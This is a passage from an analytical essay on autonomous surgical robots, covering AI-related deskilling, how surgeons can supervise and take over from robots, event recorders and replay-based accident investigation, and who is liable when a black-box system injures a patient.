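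Surgeons also need to keep the skills they need to take over from a device. The best-known evidence that AI may erode such skills comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could examine how the doctors performed on days without it.

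Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Unassisted colonoscopies | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
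| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. No other change in the table was statistically significant. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, was almost unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which using the software raised detection by 8.1 points. On those figures, doctors might find more adenomas with the software than they used to, but fewer without it.

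The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and the heavier workload could have made the doctors less thorough. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that skilled doctors can be affected too. The same pattern would also appear if some centres had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal.

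If AI was the cause, it may have changed the doctors' habits more than it reduced their skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, so losing much of their skill in three months would be surprising. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Rogelberg (2025) that he suspected overreliance on the software. A doctor who is used to seeing a marker on the screen might search less carefully when there isn't one.

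The colonoscopists still held the instrument themselves every day. A surgeon who mostly watched a robot clip and cut would get less practice, so the effect on manual skill could be larger, though nobody seems to have measured it yet. Hospitals could have surgeons perform some routine operations by hand, but patients might reasonably ask why their operations were chosen for practice.

### Previews and approvals

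The most direct remedy for an opaque policy is to show the planned motion before the robot makes it. For SRT-H, software could draw the path of each instrument over the camera image. The surgeon would still not know why the policy chose that path, but could see whether it ended on the wrong tube.

The preview has to reach further ahead than the surgeon's response time. If a takeover needs 1.5 seconds, SRT-H's two seconds of motion leave the surgeon half a second to read the path and compare it with the anatomy. The far end of the path may also change before the instrument gets there, because the robot keeps recomputing it. A longer preview gives more warning but is more likely to be wrong, especially when the tissue moves. A line drawn across the operating field can also hide the tissue underneath.

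Step-by-step approval removes the time pressure because the robot waits. In STAR's animal operations, a person had to approve each stitch before the needle fired. Approval works best when the surgeon can check the proposed step by eye. The words "clip the left tube" do not give the surgeon enough to check. If SRT-H stopped with the open clip around the tube, the surgeon could see both the tube and the exact position without needing to know how the robot chose them. The procedure has six clips and two cuts, so this would take eight approvals.

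Dissection is less suited to step-by-step approval. When a surgeon separates tissue around a duct, almost every stroke cuts something, and there may be hundreds of strokes. Frequent approval also becomes a habit. If one step in 200 were wrong, a surgeon approving eight steps per operation would see an error about once in 25 operations, and after two dozen operations without one might approve steps without looking.

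### Pausing when the model is uncertain

A robot could ask for help only when it needs it. One common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several versions of the policy and compare their outputs. If *K* versions propose movements *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, with average *ā*, their disagreement is

*u* = (1/*K*) Σₖ ‖*a*ₖ − *ā*‖²

The robot pauses when *u* exceeds a threshold. The versions tend to agree when they were trained on many similar recordings, and they may disagree in an unfamiliar situation.

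The threshold is hard to set because errors are rare. Suppose a robot makes a decision every three seconds and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that the uncertainty signal catches 90% of the dangerous decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 decisions, or a little more than eight hours of operating, the result would be:

| | Robot pauses | Robot continues |
|---|---|---|
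| Dangerous decision | 9 | 1 |
| Safe decision | 200 | 9,790 |

Only about 4% of the pauses would be justified, and a false one would come every two and a half minutes. The surgeon would soon expect any given pause to be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false pauses, but the robot would miss more of the dangerous decisions.

False alarms can directly cause harm. In the driving simulator, collisions increased in the second scenario, where the alarm was false but a car was approaching. Levendovics and colleagues think the oncoming car was probably the reason. The drivers would have been safe if the automation had carried on. In surgery, stopping can also be the wrong response, for example when a clip is half closed on a bleeding artery. Designers therefore have to specify a safe way to pause at each stage of the task.

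The versions can also agree and be wrong, because they all learned from the same recordings. When unusual anatomy looks familiar, their agreement can falsely reassure the surgeon, as a high scene similarity score can.

### No-go zones

A no-go zone is a region that the instrument may not enter, whatever the policy outputs. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) describes how robots that share control with a surgeon divide the workspace into safe, close, boundary and forbidden regions. As the surgeon moves a cutting tool toward fragile tissue, the robot pushes back with increasing force.

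An autonomous robot has no surgeon's hand to push against, so software has to limit its speed instead. The time budget suggests a rule. If *d* is the distance to the vessel and *T* is the surgeon's response time, the robot may approach no faster than

*v* = *d*/*T*

With *T* at 1.5 seconds, the speed limit is 10 mm per second at a distance of 15 mm, 3.3 at 5 mm and 1 at 1.5 mm. The vessel is then always at least 1.5 seconds away, so the surgeon has time to respond at any point. The approach from 15 mm to 1.5 mm takes about 3.5 seconds instead of 1.4 at full speed. That delay seems acceptable near a major vessel, though such delays would add up in a long dissection.

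The rule is readable, and engineers can test it without understanding the policy. But the software can apply it correctly only if it has located the vessel. On bone, the planner can mark zones on a scan beforehand, but in soft tissue the robot has to find the vessel again in each image, usually with a neural network. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists a model that predicts safe and dangerous zones of dissection during gallbladder removal. If such a model misses the artery, the software will apply the rule to the wrong area.

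Some tasks also require the robot to touch what a no-go zone would protect. SRT-H has to clip and cut the artery as well as the duct. A fixed zone around the artery would prevent the operation, and a zone that opens when the policy selects "cut the right tube" works only if the policy has chosen correctly. No-go zones are more useful for structures that the robot should never touch, such as the main bile duct.

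### Training for takeover

Simulation can make surgical teams faster in an emergency. In the cardiac-arrest study, the time to start chest compressions fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds over three rounds of training. The review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes an experiment in which teams rehearsed an emergency switch from robotic to open prostate surgery. After 20 simulations, the switch took 55.2% less time. Most errors came from doing steps in the wrong order, which practice can correct.

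A cardiac arrest has a known cause and an agreed response, but an error by a black-box model may be unlike anything in the training programme because its developers have not found it yet. Trainers could still inject artificial faults into a simulated robot, such as moving towards the wrong tube, without telling the surgeon when they will occur. This would teach surgeons to expect errors and would also provide the missing measurements of takeover time.

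Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues criticize current courses for mostly teaching surgeons to use a particular robot correctly. Surgeons may get no practice in finishing an operation after the machine stalls. They want surgeons to learn to supervise a semi-autonomous robot as an experienced surgeon oversees a trainee. The comparison is useful for deciding when to step in, but it is incomplete. A trainee can answer questions, and a supervisor gradually learns what that trainee finds difficult, whereas a software update can change a robot's weaknesses overnight.

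Better controls may help as much as training. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) tested a system that used touch feedback to guide drivers through the handover. The system reduced the average takeover time from about 8.0 to 4.4 seconds. In the Levendovics experiment, repeating the task did not make takeovers faster, although the drivers' awareness scores improved slightly.

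### More autonomy and less oversight

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the levels of autonomy, wrote that human oversight decreases as medical robots become more autonomous. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues disagree. They argue that the surgeon's role changes from performing the operation to overseeing it, and that people remain essential even with the most autonomous robots in use, because someone has to position the patient, enter the settings and choose among the robot's plans. They cite research attributing nearly 43% of equipment-related failures in surgery to incorrect configuration and settings.

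But most of it happens before the robot moves. A team can prepare an operation perfectly and still be unable to stop a cut that goes wrong halfway through. Their argument shows that autonomous surgery will need people, but not that those people can supervise the robot well while it works.

The opposing view comes mainly from research on vehicles. Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars* quotes the robotics researcher Missy Cummings, who observed in 2013 that an operator may be unable to help when the automation needs it, and may make matters worse. A surgeon has more training than a driver and a shorter task, and several members of the surgical team can watch the device. Supervision should therefore be better in the operating room, but nobody has tested how much better.

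In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every patient interviewed expected the surgeon to be physically present, and some worried about overreliance on the robot. Both concerns are reasonable, since requiring a surgeon to be in the room would not ensure that they paid attention. The da Vinci console already has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer, and an autonomous robot could stop whenever the surgeon looked away. The sensor would confirm that the surgeon was facing the screen, but not that they understood it.

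Another option is to have the surgeon perform part of the operation. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) reviews systems in which the robot assists, such as by holding tissue under tension while the surgeon cuts or clearing blood with a suction tool. Users reported a significantly lower workload when the suction robot worked autonomously. A lower workload could help the surgeon concentrate on the operation or let their attention wander, but a surgeon who is cutting has a strong reason to keep watching. The surgeon may still miss an error the assisting arm makes outside the camera's view, so there still need to be limits on how hard the robot can pull.

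## Recording and reconstructing what a device did

If a supervising surgeon fails to stop a harmful movement, investigators have to work out what went wrong. At present they depend largely on operation notes and staff memories. An event recorder would give them the log of inputs, internal states and actions that O'Sullivan and colleagues treat as the minimum for accountability. Investigators can usually establish from a good log what the robot did, but whether they can also establish why depends on the model that controlled the robot.

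### Recorders already in operating rooms

In 2006, the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov began working with engineers in Toronto on a recorder modelled on aircraft recorders, according to the American Hospital Association's *How OR 'Black Boxes' Are Helping to Improve Safety*. The resulting OR Black Box combines video and sound from the operating room with the patient's vital signs and equipment data. Grantcharov said on Stanford University IT's *AI Frontiers Podcast* (2025) that it collects 10 to 15 gigabytes per room per hour.

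Researchers have mainly used the OR Black Box, a surgical recorder, to study people. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 clinical studies of surgical recorders, all of which used the OR Black Box. The studies covered costs, safety, staff behaviour and technical skill. The recordings can also help staff investigate incidents. AAMC's *Why every operating room needs a black box* reports that Stanford staff used clips to look into a missing surgical needle.

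According to Health Data Management's *Data recorder helps to measure robotic surgery skills*, the dVLogger attaches to the da Vinci robot and records video and the movements of the instruments. In *‘Black box’ recorder tracks surgical skills in the operating room* (2018), Rheinschild describes how researchers used such data to tell novice surgeons from experts. On a remote-controlled robot, this log covers most of what an investigator needs from the machine, because the arms follow the surgeon's hands and the surgeon can be asked why an arm moved.

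Hospitals have designed these recording systems to help staff learn rather than to assign blame. At Stanford, the system blurs faces and distorts voices, and the hospital deletes recordings after 30 days, according to Stanford Medicine (2022). This protects staff, but a bile duct injury may not be discovered until after the recording is deleted. A robot's log need not contain faces or voices, so a hospital could keep it longer.

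Deciding who may use the log is harder. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, point out that aviation keeps safety investigations separate from legal claims so that people will speak openly. O'Sullivan and colleagues, by contrast, expect a surgical robot's recorder to help settle legal disputes. A hospital that wants both uses would have to tell its staff in advance that the log may be used in court.

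### What a surgical robot would have to record

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed fitting all robots with the equivalent of a flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people, such as care robots. No such standard seems to exist for surgical robots, but the draft suggests what one would contain.

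The draft's recorder stores time-stamped sensor data, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

Every field in the operational records is optional except housekeeping items such as the time and a checksum, so a manufacturer could comply without storing any images or movements. The draft was a first version for comment, and a surgical standard would have to be stricter.

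| What to log | Why an investigator needs it | Status in the draft by Winfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor input | To know what the model received | Optional |
| Model version | To rerun the right model | Optional field for the robot's version, none for the model's |
| Internal state, such as the current instruction | To find the stage at which the error began | Optional field for a decision and its reason |
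| Commands and measured positions | To tell a wrong command from a mechanical fault | Optional |
| Surgeon's interventions | To know who was in control, and when | No dedicated field |

Investigators can recompute a neural network's internal state if they have the exact input and the exact model version, so the recorder does not have to store every number inside the network. This works because a network with fixed weights produces the same features from the same input, apart from small rounding differences between processors. If the policy makes random choices, investigators also need the random numbers it used.

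The recorded input has to match exactly what the model received. The draft stores camera frames as compressed JPEG files, which look fine to a person but differ slightly from the model's input, so a rerun might not reproduce the error. Full-quality video from one high-definition camera, at 30 frames per second, would take about 670 gigabytes per hour. But many networks shrink their images before processing them. Storing the smaller images from three cameras, at 224 by 224 pixels and ten images per second each, would take only about 16 gigabytes per hour, roughly what the OR Black Box already collects.

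The draft's checksum is also too weak to rely on in a dispute. It reveals accidental damage to a record, but anyone who altered the record could calculate a new checksum to match. A log that might be used as evidence would also need a digital signature.

### When a log explains a failure

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues use an invented accident to show how investigators might use a recorder. An elderly woman called Rose falls at home, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The log has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors and that its own camera was producing faulty data. A cleaner had already told the investigators that she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which probably damaged its sensors.

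The investigators link these facts using why-because analysis. For each suspected cause, they ask whether the outcome would still have occurred without it. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, for example, but wearing it would not have brought help, because it also depended on the lost connection.

Every cause in this example is something a person can name, such as a broken connection or a dirty sensor, so the counterfactual question is easy to answer. It is much harder to answer when the suspected cause is a pattern in a network's weights.

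An early paper advocating recorders, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), claims that a record of the robot's internal states before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. The claim concerns a component that reasons about ethics. It is plausible if that component follows written rules, because each stored state would then show which rule applied.

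O'Sullivan and colleagues call a similar claim by another researcher overly optimistic. They accept that a recorder may be enough for the suturing robot STAR, because people can retrace its calculations. If STAR misplaced a stitch, people could tell from the log whether a marker had moved, the surface reconstruction was wrong or the arm had missed its target. Their doubts are about sufficiently complex learning systems, where stored "snapshots" might recreate the robot's state without explaining the failure.

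They were writing about an earlier STAR. The 2022 version has a neural network that detects pauses in breathing. If that network mistook moving tissue for still tissue, a log could not show why, but it would show that the mistake occurred and which stitch it affected. That may be all investigators need to prevent a repeat.

### A misplaced cut

The argument is harder to assess for a robot like SRT-H, which learned its movements from demonstrations. Suppose such a robot has placed three clips on the duct from the gallbladder. It should cut between the second and third, leaving two clips to seal the end that stays in the patient. Instead it cuts 8 mm away, on the patient's side of all the clips, and bile leaks from the open end. The recorder has stored this sequence:

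| Time | Event in the log |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The high-level model selects "cut the left tube" |
| 1.2 s | The low-level model outputs a path that ends 8 mm from the correct point |
| 2.1 s | The scissors reach the end of the path, within 0.2 mm of the commanded position |
| 2.4 s | The blades close |
| 2.9 s | The surgeon presses the stop button |

According to the log, the instruction was correct, so the error began in the low-level model. The arm followed the model's path, which rules out a mechanical fault. The surgeon had 1.2 seconds between the faulty path and the cut, and pressed the button half a second too late.

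Other questions remain open:

- Why did the model choose that end point?
- Did the surgeon see the path, and recognise it as wrong?
- Would the robot make the same mistake in another patient?
- Was the error already present in the training data, or did it arise from the way the network generalised?

Replay can help with the first and third. If *x* is the recorded input, *f* the archived model and *r* any random numbers it used, the movement was

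*a* = *f*(*x*, *r*)

Investigators first check that the rerun reproduces *a*. They then change one feature of the image to get *x*′, keep everything else fixed, and compute *a*′ = *f*(*x*′, *r*). A large difference between *a* and *a*′ shows that the movement depended on that feature. This applies the counterfactual test from why-because analysis to the model.

In the invented case, someone notices a bright reflection on the second clip. The replays give these results:

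| Change to the recorded image | Distance of the planned cut from the correct point |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 mm |
| Reflection on the clip removed | 0.6 mm |
| An equally bright patch removed elsewhere | 7.9 mm |
| Whole image slightly darker | 7.5 mm |

The reflection evidently mattered in this scene. To find out whether such reflections are a general hazard, the investigators add similar ones to 500 images from successful operations, and the path goes wrong in 15 of them. Something besides the reflection on the clip must therefore have contributed in the original scene. The manufacturer now has a known weakness to test for and 15 more examples to study.

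O'Sullivan and colleagues do not consider this use of a stored state. Its possibility weakens their argument somewhat, because investigators who can rerun a model can experiment on it as well as recreate the failure. They still could not explain how the network works. They would have found one condition on which the error depended, and only because someone thought to test for reflections. Moving the clip by a millimetre might also have corrected the path, in which case there would be as much reason to call the clip's position the cause as the reflection.

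Replay also becomes less reliable as investigators look further back. Changing the image at 1.2 seconds shows what the model would have commanded at that moment. If the error had begun ten seconds earlier, a different command would have moved the instruments differently, and the later camera images would no longer match the recording. Investigators would need a simulator to generate the missing images, and a learned simulator can introduce its own errors.

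Replay also requires someone to keep the old model and be willing to run it. If a manufacturer discards the previous version after an update, replay becomes impossible. Part of the appeal of recording alone is that it lets a company keep its model secret, whereas replay requires access to the model. An independent laboratory could run the tests without publishing the weights.

### The TruDi navigation system

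A dispute over the TruDi Navigation System illustrates how little investigators can conclude without such data. The system shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. The surgeon holds the instruments throughout, so the case concerns opaque guidance rather than autonomy.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, examined the system's record after Acclarent, a medical device company, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to it. The FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the announcement, and has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports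 allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Both sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

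Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when an adverse event happened. It says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury.

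Reports rose from about three a year before the change to at least 25 a year after it, but Reuters gives no figures for how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If they used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and surgeons may report more readily once they have heard of problems with a device.

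It is unclear whether the AI produced the disputed information. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen, but most of the reports concern the position of the instruments. A position error might come from the sensors that track the instruments, a poor match between the patient and the scan, or the learned software. A log of the sensor signals and displayed position, along with endoscope video, could help distinguish between these causes.

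The AI Incident Database (2026) added Ralph's case on 28 March as an alleged harm. No court seems to have ruled on either lawsuit since the Reuters report.

### What adverse-event reports leave out

The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, omit trade secrets and cannot establish blame on their own. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. About 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have had nothing to do with AI, or their authors may have been unable to tell. For example, a nurse who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen cannot tell which part of the software put it there.

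A manufacturer may know more about a device's failure than outsiders do. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each. The company may be right, but outsiders cannot check without the recordings.

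Older figures on surgical robots have a similar weakness. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues cite a study of 10,624 reports to the FDA between 2000 and 2013, which included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Surgeons performed more than 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, so there were about six reports per 1,000 procedures. This rate is more informative than a bare count, but it does not show how many of the patients would have been harmed without a robot.

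Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a standardised mechanism for reporting adverse events with surgical robots, which they expect to give regulators better evidence. For a robot with a learned policy, a useful form would at least record the model version, which functions were running autonomously, whether the surgeon intervened and who holds the log. Investigators could then group reports by model version and ask for the corresponding recordings.

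Such a system should include near misses. Staff in the English National Health Service report more than 2 million safety incidents a year, of which only about 50,000 cause moderate to severe harm or death, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues. A surgical robot could file a near-miss report automatically whenever a surgeon took over. Some of these takeovers would be unnecessary because the robot would have corrected itself. Investigators could check the robot's planned path at the moment of takeover to see whether the instrument was heading for the wrong tube.

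## Who is liable when the cause cannot be shown

In the invented case, a robot cut a patient's duct 8 mm from the correct point, and investigators found that a reflection on a clip had contributed. If the patient sues, the log shows that the robot made the cut. But in most legal systems the patient also has to prove that a person was careless or that a product was defective, and a cut in the wrong place does not automatically prove either.

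In *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, Duffourc and Gerke (2024) find that US and EU law start from much the same principles. Doctors and hospitals pay if they were at fault, and manufacturers pay if their product was defective. Duffourc and Gerke expect a gap in liability when a black-box model causes an injury even though it worked as designed and its manufacturer followed the safety regulations. If the surgeon was also careful, the patient may have nobody to claim from.

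Courts have had little chance to address this gap. Formal legal precedent is scarce, according to *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues that the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons published in November 2025. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to have decided who is liable when a surgical robot injures someone while acting on its own.

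The patient in the invented case has four possible defendants.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Care below the professional standard, which caused the injury | The surgeon had only 1.2 seconds to react |
| Hospital | Carelessness in choosing, running or staffing the robot, which caused the injury | A more careful hospital might have had the same result |
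| Maintainer | Faulty servicing or adjustment, which caused the injury | The arm moved to within 0.2 mm of the commanded position |
| Manufacturer | A defect that was present at sale and caused the injury | Nobody can point to the faulty part of the network |

### The surgeon

A surgeon owes a patient the care and skill that the profession expects in similar circumstances. To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the surgeon fell short of this standard and that this caused the injury. According to the log, the faulty path appeared 1.2 seconds before the blades closed. The surgeon therefore has a good defence, because a careful surgeon may need longer than that to take over.

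Even proof that the surgeon was careless might not establish liability. Suppose a video shows the surgeon looking at a phone. US courts ask whether the injury would have happened but for the lapse. If an attentive surgeon would have needed 1.5 seconds to react and the robot gave less warning than that, the robot would have made the cut anyway, so the lapse did not cause the injury. The less warning a robot gives, the harder it is to hold its supervisor liable, whether or not the supervisor was watching.

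The patient might have a better chance by challenging an earlier decision, such as the surgeon's choice to use the robot on anatomy its developers had never tested. That claim depends on what the surgeon could have read beforehand, so the model's opacity matters less. The surgeon would still have a defence if a considerable number of respected colleagues would have made the same choice.

Writers disagree about how well surgeons should have to understand the model. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025), in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, argue that surgeons who rely on AI during an operation need to know that it works as promised but do not necessarily need to understand its reasoning. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that surgeons may increasingly have to understand how the software produced a recommendation. That demand is reasonable for a treatment plan that a surgeon can study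 the day before, but it would be impossible to meet for a robot like SRT-H, because even the developers cannot explain a particular movement.

The standard of care may also change. *Surgery is Thinking* (Cahill, MacAonghusa and Duffourc, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who misreads the anatomy and injures a bile duct. Courts today might excuse this as human error, but they could find it negligent once AI that improves such decisions is available and a reasonable surgeon would use it. A surgeon could then face a claim for using AI carelessly or for not using it at all.

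According to the same article, recordings can create a "liability trap". A viewer who knows the outcome sees an error more clearly than the surgeon could at the time, and AI analysis may pick out anatomy that no unaided surgeon would have noticed. In a slow replay of the misplaced cut, the path would seem to head toward the wrong point for a long time. In a fair hearing, the jury would see the recording at normal speed first.

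US law has a doctrine for accidents that nobody can explain, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. According to Duffourc and Gerke, a patient injured by black-box AI would have to meet four conditions:

- The healthcare provider had exclusive control of the AI.
- Such injuries do not normally happen without negligence.
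- The patient did not contribute to the injury through negligence.
- The provider is in a better position than the patient to explain the accident.

An anaesthetised patient easily meets the third condition, but the others are doubtful. The manufacturer's control policy determined the movement, a network can fail even when everyone was careful, and the surgeon may be no better able than the patient to explain the cut. A doctrine for unexplained accidents may therefore be of little use when the machine's opacity prevents an explanation.

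### The hospital and the maintainer

A hospital may have to pay for the negligence of its staff. It also has its own duty to patients to select and maintain AI sensibly, train the people who use it and set up suitable procedures. Hashimoto and colleagues say a hospital could breach this duty by failing to install necessary updates or by keeping a system that performs poorly.

Opacity is less of an obstacle to proving such a breach, because the evidence is mostly purchase records, training certificates and maintenance logs. Causation is harder to prove. Suppose the hospital had left an update uninstalled for two months. The patient's experts could run the updated model on the recorded images. If the updated model put the cut in the right place, that would be good evidence that the delay mattered, but the experts would need access to both versions.

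A maintainer is liable if bad servicing or adjustment caused the damage. In this case, the log rules out most mechanical faults, but a worn lens coating might still have produced the reflection. If experts confirmed this, the patient would have a plausible claim against the maintainer without anyone having to explain the network, because the replays have already shown that the cut depended on the reflection.

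### The manufacturer under US law

According to Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, the manufacturer is usually liable when a surgical robot is reported to have broken down, while liability shifts to the surgeon when an injury occurs without a breakdown. This rule of thumb works poorly for robots that use learned policies, because a policy can choose the wrong place to cut while every component works normally. The absence of a breakdown is therefore weak evidence of whether the surgeon was at fault.

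Under strict product liability, a US patient must show that the product was unreasonably dangerous when it left the manufacturer's control and that this caused the injury, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts disagree about whether software alone counts as a product, but a robot is a physical object, which should make the claim easier.

A manufacturing defect, one of three kinds of defect, is a departure from the intended design, as when developers accidentally train a network on the wrong recordings. If a surgical robot has exactly the weights its developers intended, a bad cut is not evidence of a manufacturing defect.

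A marketing defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk that the manufacturer knew or should have known about. Nobody knew about the reflection before the injury, but manufacturers have to keep reviewing reports and research after the sale, so the next patient injured this way would have a much stronger claim than the first. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that properly warns the surgeon may not have to warn the patient. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a court in Washington State held that warning surgeons about the da Vinci did not excuse its manufacturer from warning the hospital that bought it.

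The third kind, a design defect, is probably the patient's best option. Most states that recognise strict product liability weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and often consider whether a reasonable alternative design existed. The patient cannot say how the network's weights should have differed, but an expert could propose a readable rule that locks the scissors unless the blades are between the second and third clips. The defect would then be the missing lock, and nobody would have to explain why the policy went wrong. The manufacturer might reply that the lock would need its own image recognition, and that the same reflection could have caused errors in that too.

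Some injuries are hard to trace even to the robot. A misplaced cut is plainly its work, but a bowel join can leak after a flawless operation. Statistics may help here, as they have in some US cases about drugs and chemicals. If *r*ᵣ is the complication rate with the robot and *r*ₛ the rate with a surgeon, the share of the robot's complications that a surgeon would have avoided is roughly

(*r*ᵣ − *r*ₛ) / *r*ᵣ

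This assumes that the robot did not also prevent complications in other patients of the same kind. Civil claims usually have to be more likely true than not, so the share must exceed one half, and the robot's rate must therefore be more than twice the surgeon's.

In the earlier example, the group of patients harmed by the robot had a complication rate of 10% with the robot and 4% with a surgeon. The share of the group's complications attributable to the robot is therefore 60%, so a patient known to belong to the group could prove causation. The same patient would fail using the overall rates, which were 2.8% with the robot and 4% with a surgeon. If nobody can tell which anatomy the robot handles badly, patients may never learn that they belong to such a group.

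Pre-emption can end a case before a court considers any of this. Product liability is mostly state law, and federal requirements for medical devices can override it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims against a device that reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked claims against a device that had gone through premarket approval, a more demanding process and the FDA's most rigorous review.

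Duffourc and Gerke report that the vast majority of AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, so pre-emption probably would not protect their manufacturers. A highly autonomous robot might instead need premarket approval. Pre-emption would then largely protect its manufacturer, although patients could still claim that the manufacturer had broken FDA requirements. Patients would therefore have fewer rights against the makers of the kind of device that worries regulators most, on the reasoning that the FDA has already weighed its risks.

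### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more general "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it. He argued that if a machine can learn and change how it behaves, its manufacturer and operator may no longer have enough control to be responsible for what it does.

The argument applies best to robots that keep learning during use. ScoPilot's algorithm does not, and developers could freeze the weights of a policy like SRT-H's before a hospital receives it. They still could not predict every movement, but they would have a good deal of control because they would have chosen the recordings, run the tests and decided that the robot was ready.

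O'Sullivan and colleagues reject the gap, partly because they think robots are seldom unpredictable in the relevant sense. Even a learning robot, they argue, works within a framework its designers have set. If a care robot delivers 100 times the right dose, it is doing its assigned task badly, which designers can foresee. They compare this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Some of its moves surprised experts, but everyone could predict that it would play to win.

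A second argument is that a robot unpredictable enough to hurt people is not safe enough, so its unpredictability is evidence of a defect. Matthias's premise would then help the patient, since the manufacturer could not escape liability by saying nobody could have foreseen what the robot did.

The first argument is sound but limited. Anyone could foresee that a robot with scissors might cut in the wrong place, even if nobody predicted this particular cut. The second argument works best where courts judge a product by the safety people expect of it. Where courts weigh risks against benefits, a manufacturer can admit that its robot sometimes errs unpredictably and still win. Suppose surgeons make such a cut in 3 of every 1,000 operations and the robot does so in 1. A court could reasonably find that the robot's design is not defective, and the injured patient would get nothing from the manufacturer.

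### Electronic persons and criminal guilt

In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament argued that traditional liability rules could not identify who should pay when a robot makes autonomous decisions. It asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A patient could then claim against the robot without tracing the error to a human.

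A robot has no money, so someone else would have to fund any compensation. O'Sullivan and colleagues mention legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's idea of a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a *peculium* was property that a master let a slave manage, and people who dealt with the slave could make claims against that property. A manufacturer or hospital could set up a similar fund for each robot. If liability were limited to the value of the fund, a badly injured patient might receive only part of the compensation due.

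A UNESCO commission found it counterintuitive to call robots persons when they lack free will, self-consciousness and moral agency. Companies lack these qualities too, and the law treats them as persons, so this objection is not decisive. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, rejected the comparison with companies because a human being behind the company is always ultimately responsible.

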